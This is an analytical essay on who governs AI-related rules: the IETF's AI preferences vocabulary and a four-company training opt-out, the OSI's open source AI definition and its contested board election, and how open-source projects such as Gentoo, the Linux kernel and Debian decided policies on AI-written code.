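The group began in January 2025 and was due to send both documents to the steering group for publication by the end of August. The plan looked feasible at first. In May the group adopted a vocabulary that Open Future had proposed. After a two-day meeting in July, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, with two issues left. The minutes of a session that month, in IETF's *AI Preferences*, record an aim to submit in August and a wish for something "good enough to be shipped quickly".

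The largest and hardest remaining issue was a proposal by some participants for a broad category covering AI use, or "inference", meaning what a finished model does with a page when it answers a question. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes how this proposal shaped the debate and led the chairs to concentrate on what the group could finish. A final call for comments on the vocabulary closed on 18 September 2025. It ended without consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which is automatically generated and has no official standing. The IETF's official log, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, is consistent with this, as it shows that the area director moved both milestones back a year on 23 September. The log shows no change to the charter since its approval.

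Keller and Thomson's August 2026 version defines "AI model training" as using a page to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. It defines "search" as an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them, with a link to the original. The definition of search excludes using a page to write summaries.

A recipe site might refuse AI training but allow search. A search engine may then list the site's lasagne recipe with a link and a short excerpt, but an AI company should not train a chatbot on it. If someone asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe, and the chatbot fetches the page and rewrites it in the answer, neither category applies, because the model's parameters haven't changed and the summary isn't search. The site's preference for that use is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat an unknown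 preference. This use may matter most to the site, since someone who already has the recipe has little reason to click.

People disagree about the remedy more because of power and scope than file formats. Publishers fear an imbalance of power, and minutes from March 2026 record the worry that a site which opts out of AI training could vanish from search results. But an IETF blog post about the group explains that a broad refusal of "AI" would cover too much, because search engines now use AI throughout their systems. The post favours preferences about purpose, such as training a model or presenting a page to users in a certain way, over preferences about the technology involved.

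Other critics want the group to do less. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, objected in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026) that automated access to public pages helps journalists report news and researchers find security flaws. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, in the newsletter digitalmedusa, argues that end users are missing from the debate. A broad opt-out could block summaries, translations and assistants they depend on. A reader who needs a page in simple Portuguese and a publisher who loses visits to AI summaries both have a real interest, and protocol expertise cannot determine which should come first.

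The chairs responded by narrowing the task. By March 2026 they had removed many of the contentious terms and were aiming for a "minimum viable product". A proposal on "AI output", which had seemed promising at a meeting in Zurich, had since attracted criticism. Mark Nottingham, one of the two chairs, told the IETF session that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The session ended after 25 minutes. According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group reviewed use cases at a further meeting in Toronto that April, and two participants asked for finer-grained signals, particularly on how private agreements override a site's general preference.

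The group also missed its August 2026 milestone. The version that Keller and Thomson published on 19 August opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus, in whole or in part. Cooper reports that by November the group had nearly settled the definition of training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on search. It was still arguing about the broader category. Posts on the public mailing list that month were about the agenda for a meeting in San Francisco and a possible meeting in February 2027.

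### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a training opt-out that the working group had not adopted. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had written it as an individual draft. Anyone may submit individual drafts to the IETF, and they have no formal standing. The IETF receives more than 1,000 of them each year, according to Cooper.

A robots.txt file consists of groups of lines, each headed by the name of a crawler. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts a label for a purpose, such as AI training, where the crawler's name would go. The file format doesn't change, so many existing crawlers could read the new instruction immediately. The working group's own draft on attaching preferences contains a similar mechanism, but it uses new syntax that crawlers would have to be updated to read. That draft had expired by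 July 2026 because nobody had posted a new version for six months.

This helps small publishers, because a few lines replace a list of crawlers that needs constant updating. Cooper points out that the proposal has no signal for search, although two of the companies behind it control almost the whole web search market and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. Cooper also notes that it doesn't cover the uses that now matter most to many publishers, such as chatbot answers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's participation as voluntary, and the promise covers training of its foundational generative models.

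All four companies plan to support the signal by 2027, and Cooper expects that it may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. Participants can't use the appeals procedure to stop this, because it lets them challenge a chair's decision and here there has been no decision. The companies have announced how their own crawlers will behave, which they were always free to do.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all taken an active part in the group for two years, though OpenAI had contributed little. Kelley also submitted the proposal to the IETF, where anyone can criticise it, so it would be unfair to call this simple capture. But publishers who hold out for a broader category can no longer say that there will be no standard without them. A working signal now exists without their agreement, and the companies have less reason to concede anything on search or chatbot answers to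 get it.

### Speed and consent

| | JTC 21 | AI Preferences group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Confidential minutes, drafts and employers; the full draft becomes public at the enquiry | Public mailing list, minutes and drafts throughout |
| Membership | Experts whom national institutes appoint | Anyone who joins the mailing list |
| Contestation | Comments at the enquiry, votes by institutes, formal objections by governments or Parliament | Objections that the group must answer, then appeals by any participant |
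| Expertise | A broad committee with too few people to write the technical requirements | Strong on protocols, with few people who speak for readers |
| Result by December 2026 | One cited standard | No finished standard, and a rival signal from four companies |

The last row is weaker evidence for closed drafting than it seems. EN 18286 came from an ordinary working group that involved a consumer organisation from the start, and the small drafting group of October 2025 was for other texts. None of the delayed standards had reached the Official Journal by October 2026, so it is not yet clear that the small group saved any time, though the drafts might have been even later without it.

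By December 2026, the IETF group had been at work for 23 months. In April 2025, 23 months after the Commission's request, JTC 21 had also delivered nothing and was missing its first deadline. JTC 21 had by far the larger job, with ten subjects to cover compared with the IETF group's two short documents, but it also had EU grants for some participants, a law to interpret and officials urging it on. On this evidence, open drafting does not look especially slow for rule-making on AI.

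Open drafting only partly preserves consent. The AI Preferences group has not imposed a rule on any of its participants, who have used their power to refuse, and the warning at the top of its August draft is more candid than most official documents. But a refusal leaves existing practice in place, which suits some parties better than others. While the group argued about chatbot answers, companies went on fetching pages for them, which hurt publishers without a signal. Consent mattered most from those who could act without the group, as the four companies then did.

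JTC 21 may so far have given up less consent than the October package suggests. EN 18286 appears to have had its formal vote, and the drafts for which the boards might skip that vote had not reached that stage by October. The loss will come when the first of those drafts becomes a European standard while substantial public comments wait for the next version.

Two cases are not enough to show that openness caused any of this. The committees differ in size, subject, legal backing and the number of interests at the table, and only one of them has an authority that can threaten to write the rules itself. The evidence also makes JTC 21 look more united than the IETF group, because its disagreements are less public. Anyone can read two years of quarrels in the IETF's archive, whereas those in JTC 21 surface as a line in a newsletter or an unnamed objection in the trade press.

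Comparing JTC 21 before and after October 2025 would be fairer, because the law, the subject and most of the experts stayed the same. If the six drafts draw many more "no" votes or unanswered comments than EN 18286 did, that would be decent evidence that the shortcut did some harm. The national institutes and CEN have those figures. Outsiders can at least hold the boards to their promise that JTC 21 will start on the next version, with the postponed comments, immediately after each standard comes out.

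## The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a Californian charity, has influence because other people choose to rely on its definitions. Its texts have no legal force of their own, and it doesn't write protocols that crawlers and websites have to share. Its Open Source Definition sets ten conditions for distributing software, and a company that finds an OSI-approved licence on a piece of code can usually use the code without asking a lawyer to read the terms. Most people who rely on the definition have never joined the OSI. According to Brockmeier's *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024), an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the OSI's directors that year that the definition also serves as a kind of risk statement, which helps when arguing for open-source software in government.

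AI companies were already using the label. Meta called its Llama models open source, although their licence restricts who may use them and for what. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act sets its own conditions for the exemption, so the OSI's definition has no legal force there. But regulators will have to interpret those conditions and may look at how the field uses the term.

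### How the OSI drafted it

The OSI began consulting on AI in 2022. Mer Joyce, a facilitator, helped run the drafting, and staff held workshops on several continents. In early 2024, four working groups each examined an existing AI system, including Meta's Llama 2 and the openly developed BLOOM. Their members voted on whether a person would need each part of the system to use, study, modify and share it. Staff turned the results into drafts that anyone could criticise on a public forum, and volunteers tested the later drafts on real models. The OSI announced version 1.0 of the definition on 28 October 2024 at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina.

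An outsider could follow this process far more easily than the work of JTC 21. But the people who voted in the working groups were volunteers, and the board made the final decision. Thierry Carrez, then the OSI's vice chair, told an audience in Raleigh that the organisation's traditional constituency had been only one of the voices, and that this had caused frustration. Programmers had built the OSI's reputation, but AI researchers, regulators and companies would use the new term too, and no rule settles how much each group's opinion should count.

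Organisations could also endorse the definition, as Mozilla and the software company SUSE did. Pamela Chestek, a former OSI board member, asked candidates in the 2025 board election for their views in the forum thread *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?* One participant reported there that some university open-source offices and a consortium of research libraries had issued endorsements or statements of support. Such statements are decent evidence that people outside the OSI read the text and found it useful, but weak evidence of consensus, because a list of endorsements omits organisations that read the text and rejected it.

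### Can a model be open source if its training data is secret?

The Open Source Definition requires a program's source code, the form in which a programmer would change the program. An AI model has no exact equivalent, because its behaviour depends on parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training program computes from data. The 2024 definition of open source AI requires developers to release the parameters and the code that trained and runs the system. They must also describe the training data in enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. They must say where to get any public data they used, but they may withhold data they cannot share.

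Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It publishes the parameters, the code and a description of how many patients the images came from, which scanners took them and how doctors labelled them, but privacy law prevents it from publishing the images. The model can still be open source under the 2024 definition, and a clinic abroad could retrain it on its own patients' X-rays. However, a researcher might suspect that the model has learned to recognise the portable scanner used for the sickest patients instead of the disease. The description might reveal this risk, but the researcher would need the images, or similar ones, to test for it properly.

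Carrez defended the definition in Raleigh partly on grounds of cost. He argued that if only a handful of companies and governments can afford to rebuild a large model, rebuilding is not a practical goal for open source AI, and cheaper ways of adapting models matter more. Commenters on Brockmeier's article replied that ordinary hardware can train small models, and that few people had the tools to work on software in the early days of open source either. Carrez's argument works for the largest models, but it doesn't justify giving the label to a small model whose data isn't shared, when a university could easily retrain it.

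A participant in Chestek's thread cited Open-R1 as a sign that a good description can be enough. The project aims to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 from its published recipe without the original data. It supports the definition when the goal is to rebuild a model's abilities, but a substitute dataset may lack the flaws that made the original model behave badly. A researcher on open source AI who had contributed to the OSI's consultation objected that academics care more about access to data than about licences, and preferred to treat openness as a matter of degree. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework does so by sorting models into classes, while the OSI wanted a yes-or-no answer.

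Richard Fontana, a former OSI director, made the most detailed case against the definition in the thread. He argued that the OSI had tried to settle the hardest question in the field too early, with a compromise that satisfied almost nobody. He found the text unclear about which parts of the training process a developer must release, and doubted that the few models suggested as meeting the definition did so. He thought the OSI should have concentrated on licences that discriminate against certain people or uses, which the old definition already rules out and nearly everyone agrees are not open source. It could have rejected Llama's licence on that ground without taking a position on training data.

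Another participant asked whether repealing the definition would make it harder for the OSI to object to companies that release only a model's parameters.

| What the developer releases | Old definition only | 2024 definition | A definition requiring the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters under a licence that bars some users | Not open source | Not open source | Not open source |
| Parameters alone, under an approved licence | No settled answer | Not open source | Not open source |
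| Parameters, code and a full description of private data | No settled answer | Open source | Not open source |
| All of these and the data itself | Open source | Open source | Open source |

Critics who want the data released have reason to hesitate over repealing the 2024 definition, since it is stricter than having no rule. Fontana accepted that the definition might in theory strengthen the OSI's position, but said the OSI was not publicly using it against releases that misuse the label. He said he would rather tolerate some misuse while practice matured.

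The two sides also disagreed about whether the definition had any influence. Fontana said it had not changed companies' behaviour. A participant who gives talks on the definition in Japan replied that Japanese companies had since mostly stopped calling their models open source and just named the licence they used. This is one observation from someone with an interest in the definition's success, but the change is specific enough for others to check.

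Carlo Piana, a sitting director seeking re-election, argued in *A Vision for OSI's Future* (2025) that waiting for years would have let opportunists dilute the term, and that the AI Act made an immediate definition necessary. McCoy Smith, another candidate, had watched OSI staff travel the world to collect comments and rejected the charge that they had rushed. Even if both were right about the amount of consultation, that would not answer Fontana's complaint that it had not produced agreement.

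### The 2025 board election

Fontana and Bradley Kuhn, who works for a non-profit that supports free software projects, took the dispute into the OSI's board election. Fontana stood for a seat on which paying individual members voted, and Kuhn for one on which affiliated organisations voted. The first of the four proposals in their shared reform platform was to repeal the AI definition and study the subject for perhaps five or ten years before adopting another, though they would have accepted turning the existing definition into non-binding recommendations. They also wanted to narrow the agreement that directors sign, which required them to "support publicly all Board decisions".

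A third reformer, Luke Faraone, never reached the ballot. The OSI treated Faraone's nomination as late because it arrived after 23:59 UTC on the closing day, which is 3:59 in the afternoon in California. According to Kuhn's *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), only one of at least three emails gave the time, the website gave only the date, and the nomination form still worked after the cut-off. The OSI could say that it was applying the same deadline to everyone, but a deadline protects candidates equally only if they can all find out what it is.

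The OSI had also announced two seats for individual members and one for affiliates, when there was actually one for individual members and two for affiliates. It corrected the mistake on its website on 3 March, after nominations had closed. By then Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, had decided not to nominate Faraone for what it thought was the only affiliate seat, because Kuhn was already standing for it. Kuhn asked the OSI to reopen nominations, although he expected that to bring him more rivals. FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* dates the correction to after the voting and treats it as part of a plan against the reformers. Kuhn's post is better evidence, since he wrote it on the day of the change. He attributed the mistakes to human error and said the election was not rigged.

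Ballots went out on 7 March. Within twelve hours, OSI staff emailed affiliates that at least one candidate had contacted them without their consent. Staff said that the OSI does not share affiliates' addresses and that candidates could talk to voters on its forum. Kuhn had found contacts at 55 of about 76 affiliates himself and written to them. He said that neither of the two mandatory candidate briefings had forbidden this. Protecting affiliates from unwanted email is a fair aim, but election staff should not comment on a candidate's campaign during voting.

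The most serious dispute began after the vote. According to the petition that FOSS Force quotes, about an hour after voting ended the OSI emailed the eleven candidates who were not sitting directors and gave them 47 hours to sign the board agreement or face disqualification. In earlier years only the winners had signed, when they took their seats. Kuhn and Fontana returned copies with the clause on public support struck out. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, missed the deadline because he did not check his email in time.

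The OSI left all three candidates out of the count. Its *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explains, without naming them, that two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* reports that Stefano Maffulli, then the executive director, told Kuhn that the document Kuhn and Fontana signed was not the one the board had sent or everyone else had signed.

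Piana and Smith had defended the clause before the vote. Piana said directors may disagree in private but owe the organisation public support once the board has decided, and that those who can't accept this should step aside. Smith feared that public dissent by directors would damage the legitimacy of the board's decisions. Many company boards expect something similar, and the OSI was entitled to ask every director to accept the same terms, but the timing is much harder to defend. If the OSI had announced the condition before nominations, Kuhn and Fontana could have withdrawn, negotiated or campaigned against it, and voters would have known what they were choosing. In April the board conceded that it needed to check candidates' eligibility before voting begins, and said it would ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they were nominated.

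### What the missing count conceals

Voters ranked the candidates in order of preference. When a candidate drops out of such a count, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next candidate listed. If a voter ranked Fontana first, the published count treated the voter's second choice as the first. A ballot that ranked only excluded candidates would have had no names left.

| Voters | Ballots | Empty | Valid | Candidates counted | Seats | Votes that guaranteed a seat |
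|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 48 | 1 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Individual members | 159 | 11 | 148 | 5 | 1 | 75 |

Piana and Ruth Suehle won the affiliate seats, and Smith won the individual one. Some of the eleven empty ballots may have named only Fontana or Hensel, if Hensel stood for the individual seat, but the published figures don't show whether any did. The results page could look much the same whether Fontana had seven first preferences or seventy.

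Ian Kelling, a board member of the Free Software Foundation, and Aaron Wolf, another free software advocate, started the petition for the full results. The FOSS Force writer who reported on the petition had also signed it. Including the three excluded candidates in the count would have done the OSI little harm, since the board could still have refused to seat any of them. The OSI's reason for excluding them concerned their fitness to serve, and doesn't explain why voters should not learn how many people supported each candidate.

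The OSI later described the elections as a way to gather the community's priorities. For that purpose, votes for ineligible candidates were as useful as any others, and perhaps more so, because two of the three were campaigning on the OSI's most disputed decision. If Fontana had won, the board would have had to explain why it was keeping the AI definition and refusing to seat him. By excluding him before the result was known, it avoided finding out whether it owed that explanation. Even a full count would not have been a referendum on the definition, though, because people also vote for candidates they know or trust.

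### An advisory vote that voters took for binding

Under the OSI's bylaws, the vote was only advisory, and the board fills its own seats. The OSI's *Board Elections*, a page from 2021, describes a "member-elected Board of Directors" but adds in the same passage that the results are advisory. The board usually appointed the candidates who came first, so voters had little reason to study the bylaws.

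Kuhn argued before the count that a half-hearted advisory election "seems designed to manufacture consent", and said he would support the OSI if it dropped the elections and let the board choose its members openly. He saw a real advantage in boards that choose their own members, because in an election a company can buy memberships for its employees and outvote everyone else. In 2025, 148 people cast valid individual ballots. If a voting membership cost $50, a company could have outvoted them all by enrolling 149 employees for $7,450. A binding vote would have given companies more reason to do this.

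An organisation that wants advice from its voters should therefore say on the ballot that the board decides, say beforehand whom it would refuse to appoint, and publish every vote. If the board rejects the advice, it should explain why. An organisation that wants its voters to decide needs stronger protection against bought votes, such as membership based on contributions. Kuhn points out that the GNOME Foundation, which supports a widely used desktop for Linux, admits members on that basis.

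The case for these precautions rests on one election, which became well known because it went wrong. Other charities may have run advisory votes for decades without trouble or publicity. A single case can't show how often such votes cause disputes, or whether a different procedure would have spared the AI definition from criticism. It can show how trust breaks down, and the evidence here is fairly good because the OSI and its critics agree on the main facts: the vote was advisory, the agreement came late, and the count left out three candidates. They disagree mostly about motives. A community member who replied to the OSI's 2026 announcement on its forum saw no fault that would have changed the outcome and believed that staff had acted in good faith, but thought the process was easy to mistake for an ordinary election.

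### The pause and the review of 2026

In January 2026 the OSI's interim executive director, Deb Bryant, proposed cancelling that spring's board election. The Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) records three reasons. Only one of the three employees who had run earlier elections still worked there, a new executive director would soon arrive, and the elections had not made the board more representative, as intended. Josh Berkus opposed the cancellation, and the other directors approved it. The minutes also record that the OSI was short of money because a grant was late.

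Bryant's public explanation, the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update*, was blunter than the April 2025 review, in which the board referred to "limitations and corner cases" in its procedures. Bryant wrote that the experiment had caused confusion, strain and a loss of trust, and called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". The turnout supports the last point. Kuhn had reached much the same conclusion ten months earlier, while asking the OSI to correct the election then under way.

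The board set up a working group to recommend, by September 2026, a better way of choosing directors. All six initial members were sitting directors, including Piana and Suehle, who chaired it. With no election that spring, the board also extended two directors' terms until October, according to Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). The bylaws describe a board that fills its own seats, and nothing in that description makes this improper, but people who doubted how the directors had got their seats now had to rely on those directors to review the process. In March the board discussed opening the group to outsiders and looked forward to working with Berkus in it after his term ended, according to Open Source Initiative's *2026-03-20 Board Meeting* (2026).

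The group also used the *OSI Governance Survey* to ask the public how the OSI should select directors. It promised to analyse the answers by type of stakeholder and to keep individual responses confidential. Confidentiality protects people who criticise an organisation they work with. But unless the group publishes the totals, outsiders can't compare its recommendations with what respondents asked for, the same problem that the 2025 count created.

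The review's mandate pointed towards a board that keeps appointing its own members, with more continuous consultation in place of a yearly vote. On 2 December 2026 the OSI published the working group's update, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised*. Its summary describes the aim as comprehensive and transparent governance that fits both the bylaws and the needs of the ecosystem.

Several directors had called version 1.0 of the AI definition a starting point, and Chestek had predicted in Raleigh that its principles would last while the details of implementation would change. More than two years later, the OSI still lists version 1.0 as the current text, so the hospital in the earlier example could still call its model open source without releasing any X-rays. The OSI held its first Open Source AI Salons in the autumn of 2026, according to its November newsletter, *Open Source AI Salons and What's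 Next* (2026).

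## Who decides whether AI-written code is allowed in open-source projects

The OSI's definition concerns which AI models deserve a label, but projects that take code from the public have a more pressing question, which is whether contributors may use AI models to write it. A contributor usually sends a change to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who reviews it and accepts or rejects it. A model can write a plausible 300-line change in a few minutes, while the maintainer may need an hour to check it. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of 67 prominent projects, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) conclude that AI has made code easier to write but not easier to review, and that projects have far more to settle than whether to ban AI.

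Some projects left the decision on whether to allow AI-written code to an elected council, some left it to senior maintainers, and Debian put the question to every member. These projects can be compared more closely than JTC 21 and the IETF because they were all deciding almost the same thing.

### Councils and maintainers

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs. Its developers elect a seven-member council. On 27 February 2024, council member Michał Górny proposed a ban on AI-made contributions because of copyright, quality and ethical concerns (Tux Machines, *Gentoo Linux tells AI-generated code contributions to fork off*, 2024). The council unanimously adopted the wording from the mailing list on 14 April (Górny, *AI policy approved*, 2024).

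Gentoo's ban covers anything a contributor makes with the help of a language model. It does not cover the outside projects that Gentoo packages, even if their authors used AI. The council can reconsider the ban if someone makes a case for a tool without these problems. The ban appears to still be in force, since Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) shows the original motion with no amendment, and Debian developers who wanted a ban borrowed from it in July 2026.

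Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, also has a council, which published a draft AI policy in September 2025, took comments and approved a policy in October. Contributors may use AI but are responsible for what they submit, and they must disclose the tool if a significant part of the contribution comes from it unchanged. At LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, contributors debated a public proposal called "human in the loop". By February 2026, LLVM had a policy that allows AI use if a person reads and understands the result before asking others to review it.

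Linus Torvalds has the last word on what goes into the Linux kernel, the core program that all these distributions share, and relies on maintainers who each look after a part. The kernel has no elected legislature. The maintainers' 2025 summit ended with a promise to put something about AI in writing but no commitment to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The kernel community's Technical Advisory Board produced a policy, which went to a public mailing list in December, and Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, 2026). It allowed contributors to use AI, but only a person could sign off a patch, and patches with AI help were to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model.

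Maintainers soon disagreed about the tag. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (LLM stands for large language model), arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the patch and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches. Another proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, called for dropping the rule. Its supporters argued that the tag data was flawed and that nobody had explained its purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied on the mailing list that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

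In October the Linux maintainers stopped asking contributors to state in the permanent record of changes how they made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), which attacks the decision, quotes an account saying that the maintainers still want this information, but in the covering letter. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Torvalds called a ban on AI "utterly stupid".

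| Project | Who decided | Consultation | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Elected council | Mailing list | April 2024 | Ban |
| Fedora | Council | Public draft and comments | October 2025 | Allowed; disclosure required for substantial unchanged output |
| LLVM | Contributors, by discussion | Public proposal | By February 2026 | Allowed if a person understands and checks the result |
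| Linux kernel | Senior maintainers, with Torvalds | Summit and mailing list | February 2026 | Allowed with a tag, until October 2026 |
| Debian | All developers, by vote | Mailing list, then three weeks of formal discussion | August 2026 | Allowed; disclosure encouraged |

### Debian's two years of hesitation

Debian is one of the oldest Linux distributions, and Ubuntu and many others are based on it. Its developers can settle a question with a binding vote called a general resolution, whereas the OSI's elections are advisory.

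In 2024, Debian's developers first considered following Gentoo in banning AI contributions. LWN's *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* reports that Russ Allbery, a long-standing developer, thought a ban would be unenforceable and would go against Debian's habit of letting people choose their own tools. He also pointed out that upstream software would still expose Debian to the copyright risk.

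A year later, Debian nearly voted on a related question. Its Free Software Guidelines determine what may enter its main archive, and the OSI based its definition of open source on them. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that in April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that an AI model released without its training data should fail the guidelines, even under a free licence. The proposal would have kept the hospital's pneumonia model out of the archive, although the OSI would call that model open source. Zhou withdrew the proposal after other developers asked for more time. Hartman also withdrew an alternative, which had too few supporters to reach the ballot, to avoid an accidental vote "we are not ready for" (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025).

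In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum tried again, this time with a draft on contributions to Debian. It would have allowed AI-written work if contributors understood it, took responsibility for it and labelled it. The label was compulsory when a significant part of the work came from a tool without modification, according to *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*. Nussbaum planned to submit the draft formally within days. A developer objected that this left people without a vote too little time to comment, and Nussbaum (2026) replied that the formal stage would still give everyone three or four weeks.

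Others objected to the draft's substance. In one reply (2026), a critic accused AI companies of trying to make everyone complicit in unethical behaviour and urged Debian to take a stand. Thorsten Glaser proposed a rule that code written with a model could be no freer than the model itself. Another developer (2026) pointed out that this rule would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python language and everything that depends on them. Debian's archive (2026) holds 67 messages from that month. The argument then died down without a vote.

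### Eight proposals

Matthias Geiger, who wanted a ban, restarted the debate in July. The full record is in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Formal discussion began on 23 July and was extended to 13 August, and developers wrote seven alternatives to Geiger's text. A proposal needs only five supporters to reach the ballot, and some people supported proposals to give voters more options, not because they favoured them. Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues, for example, seconded both the complete ban and a proposal to accept AI work.

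Under Nussbaum's text, which had softened since February, contributors "should" disclose substantial use in whatever form they liked. The winning text was Marc Haber's "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for its quality and legality. They should keep confidential material, such as unpublished security reports, away from outside AI services unless they have authorisation, and consult others before making large automated changes. The text encourages disclosure but does not require it. It leaves open whether anyone can own the copyright in AI output.

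Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that the decision adds no new check. Debian package reviewers still have only the code itself as evidence.

### How Debian counts a ranked ballot

In an ordinary vote on eight proposals, supporters of similar texts would split their votes, making the result nearly meaningless. Debian therefore asks voters to rank the options, with ties allowed, and always includes "None of the above" as an option.

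The count first compares each proposal with "None of the above". The number of voters who prefer the proposal must reach a quorum of 1.5 times the square root of the number of developers. With 1,045 developers that is 48.5, so 49 voters are enough. They must also outnumber the voters who prefer "None of the above", by at least three to one if the proposal changes the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles.

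The remaining proposals are then compared in pairs, as if each pair were a separate election. Suppose 100 developers rank three options: a ban, permission with a compulsory label, and permission without a label.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | Label | No label |
| 35 | No label | Label | Ban |
| 25 | Label | No label | Ban |

If only first choices counted, the ban would win with 40 votes, although 60 people like it least. When the options are compared in pairs, the label wins despite having the fewest first choices, because it beats the ban by 60 to 40 and permission without a label by 65 to 35. Voting theorists call an option that beats each rival in this way the Condorcet winner, after the mathematician whose jury theorem supports small expert groups.

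Sometimes no option beats every other. This happens if 40 voters rank the options ban, label, no label; 35 rank them label, no label, ban; and 25 rank them no label, ban, label. The ban then beats the label by 65 to 35, the label beats no label by 75 to 25, and no label beats the ban by 60 to 40. Debian's rules discard the weakest defeat, here the ban's 60 to 40 loss to no label, and the ban wins because nothing else beats it.

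### What the developers chose

According to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), Haber's text beat every other option head-to-head in the August vote. The secretary tallied 425 ballots, a turnout of 41%.

| Proposal | Effect | Disclosure | For and against, compared with "None of the above" | Haber's text against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban, written into the Social Contract | | 144–257 | 287–115 |
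| B (Nussbaum) | Allow under conditions | Contributors should disclose substantial use | 267–139 | 203–148 |
| C | Discourage AI; forbid AI-written messages to people | Required | 176–230 | 272–127 |
| D | Allow for Debian's own work | Contributors should mark it | 259–146 | 232–115 |
| E (Haber) | Allow under the ordinary rules | Encouraged | 281–126 | |
| F | Discourage without forbidding | Encouraged | 276–133 | 210–130 |
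| G | Forbid AI output; allow AI for research and analysis | | 213–192 | 251–139 |
| H | Discourage on climate grounds | Welcome | 225–176 | 244–154 |

The complete ban needed three supporters for every opponent but had only about one for every two opponents, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. Yet 115 developers, more than a quarter of those who voted, preferred it to the winning text, and 154 preferred the climate statement.

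The outcome depended heavily on which proposals were on the ballot. Developers preferred Proposal G to "None of the above" by 213 to 192, so if G had been the only proposal, the same rankings would have forbidden AI output. Haber's text would also have passed alone, by more than two to one. A council that votes on a single motion, as Gentoo's did, learns whether its members prefer that motion to nothing, but not whether they would have preferred something else.

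The vote is weaker evidence of support for particular clauses. Haber's text beat Nussbaum's by 203 to 148, but the two texts differ on more than disclosure, so nobody can tell which difference influenced voters.

Hertzog (2026) explains his ballot in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*. He would make AI disappear if he could, but he ranked Nussbaum's text and proposal D joint first because he expected a ban to drive away newcomers and thought a Debian statement would have little effect on politicians. He ranked Haber's text fifth, below four proposals that acknowledged the concerns about AI but above "None of the above" and all the bans. He was glad ballots were secret because he feared his opinion might cost him friends.

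The secretary had to issue a corrected ballot on the day voting opened. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), a page on Debian's servers that helped voters compare the options, carries a warning that a language model helped to produce it.

### Leaving and forking

Members who lose a vote can leave. Prakash (2026), in *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, reports that Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded four of the proposals against AI, resigned within days, writing that neutrality amounted to "active collaboration". In messages collected in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, Haber regretted the loss of contributors but accepted that some would have left whichever side won. Another developer was sorry that the winning text ignored the concerns of a "very large minority". Before the result, Hertzog had predicted departures either way. No one has published a count, so one named resignation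 is weak evidence of how many people left and no evidence of how many would have left under a ban.

Debian's users had no vote. Joey Hess, who left the Debian project twelve years ago but still uses the operating system, wrote on joeyh.name that it was no longer his place to steer but "I'm still a passenger and I still have opinions". Prakash found users on social media talking of switching to BSD, a separate family of operating systems. Users can switch more easily than a job applicant can avoid a hiring system, though a company with thousands of Debian servers cannot switch quickly.

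Determined contributors can fork a project. After Debian's technical committee chose a new program called systemd in 2014 to start and manage other programs, opponents created Devuan, a version of Debian without it. They had to replace only one component and could keep taking most packages from Debian. A fork without AI-written code would be far harder to maintain, because such code also arrives from upstream projects. Even Geiger's ban exempted upstream software. Slashdot commenters argued that a distribution could stay on an old version of the kernel, but its volunteers would have to write every later security fix themselves without copying the official one.

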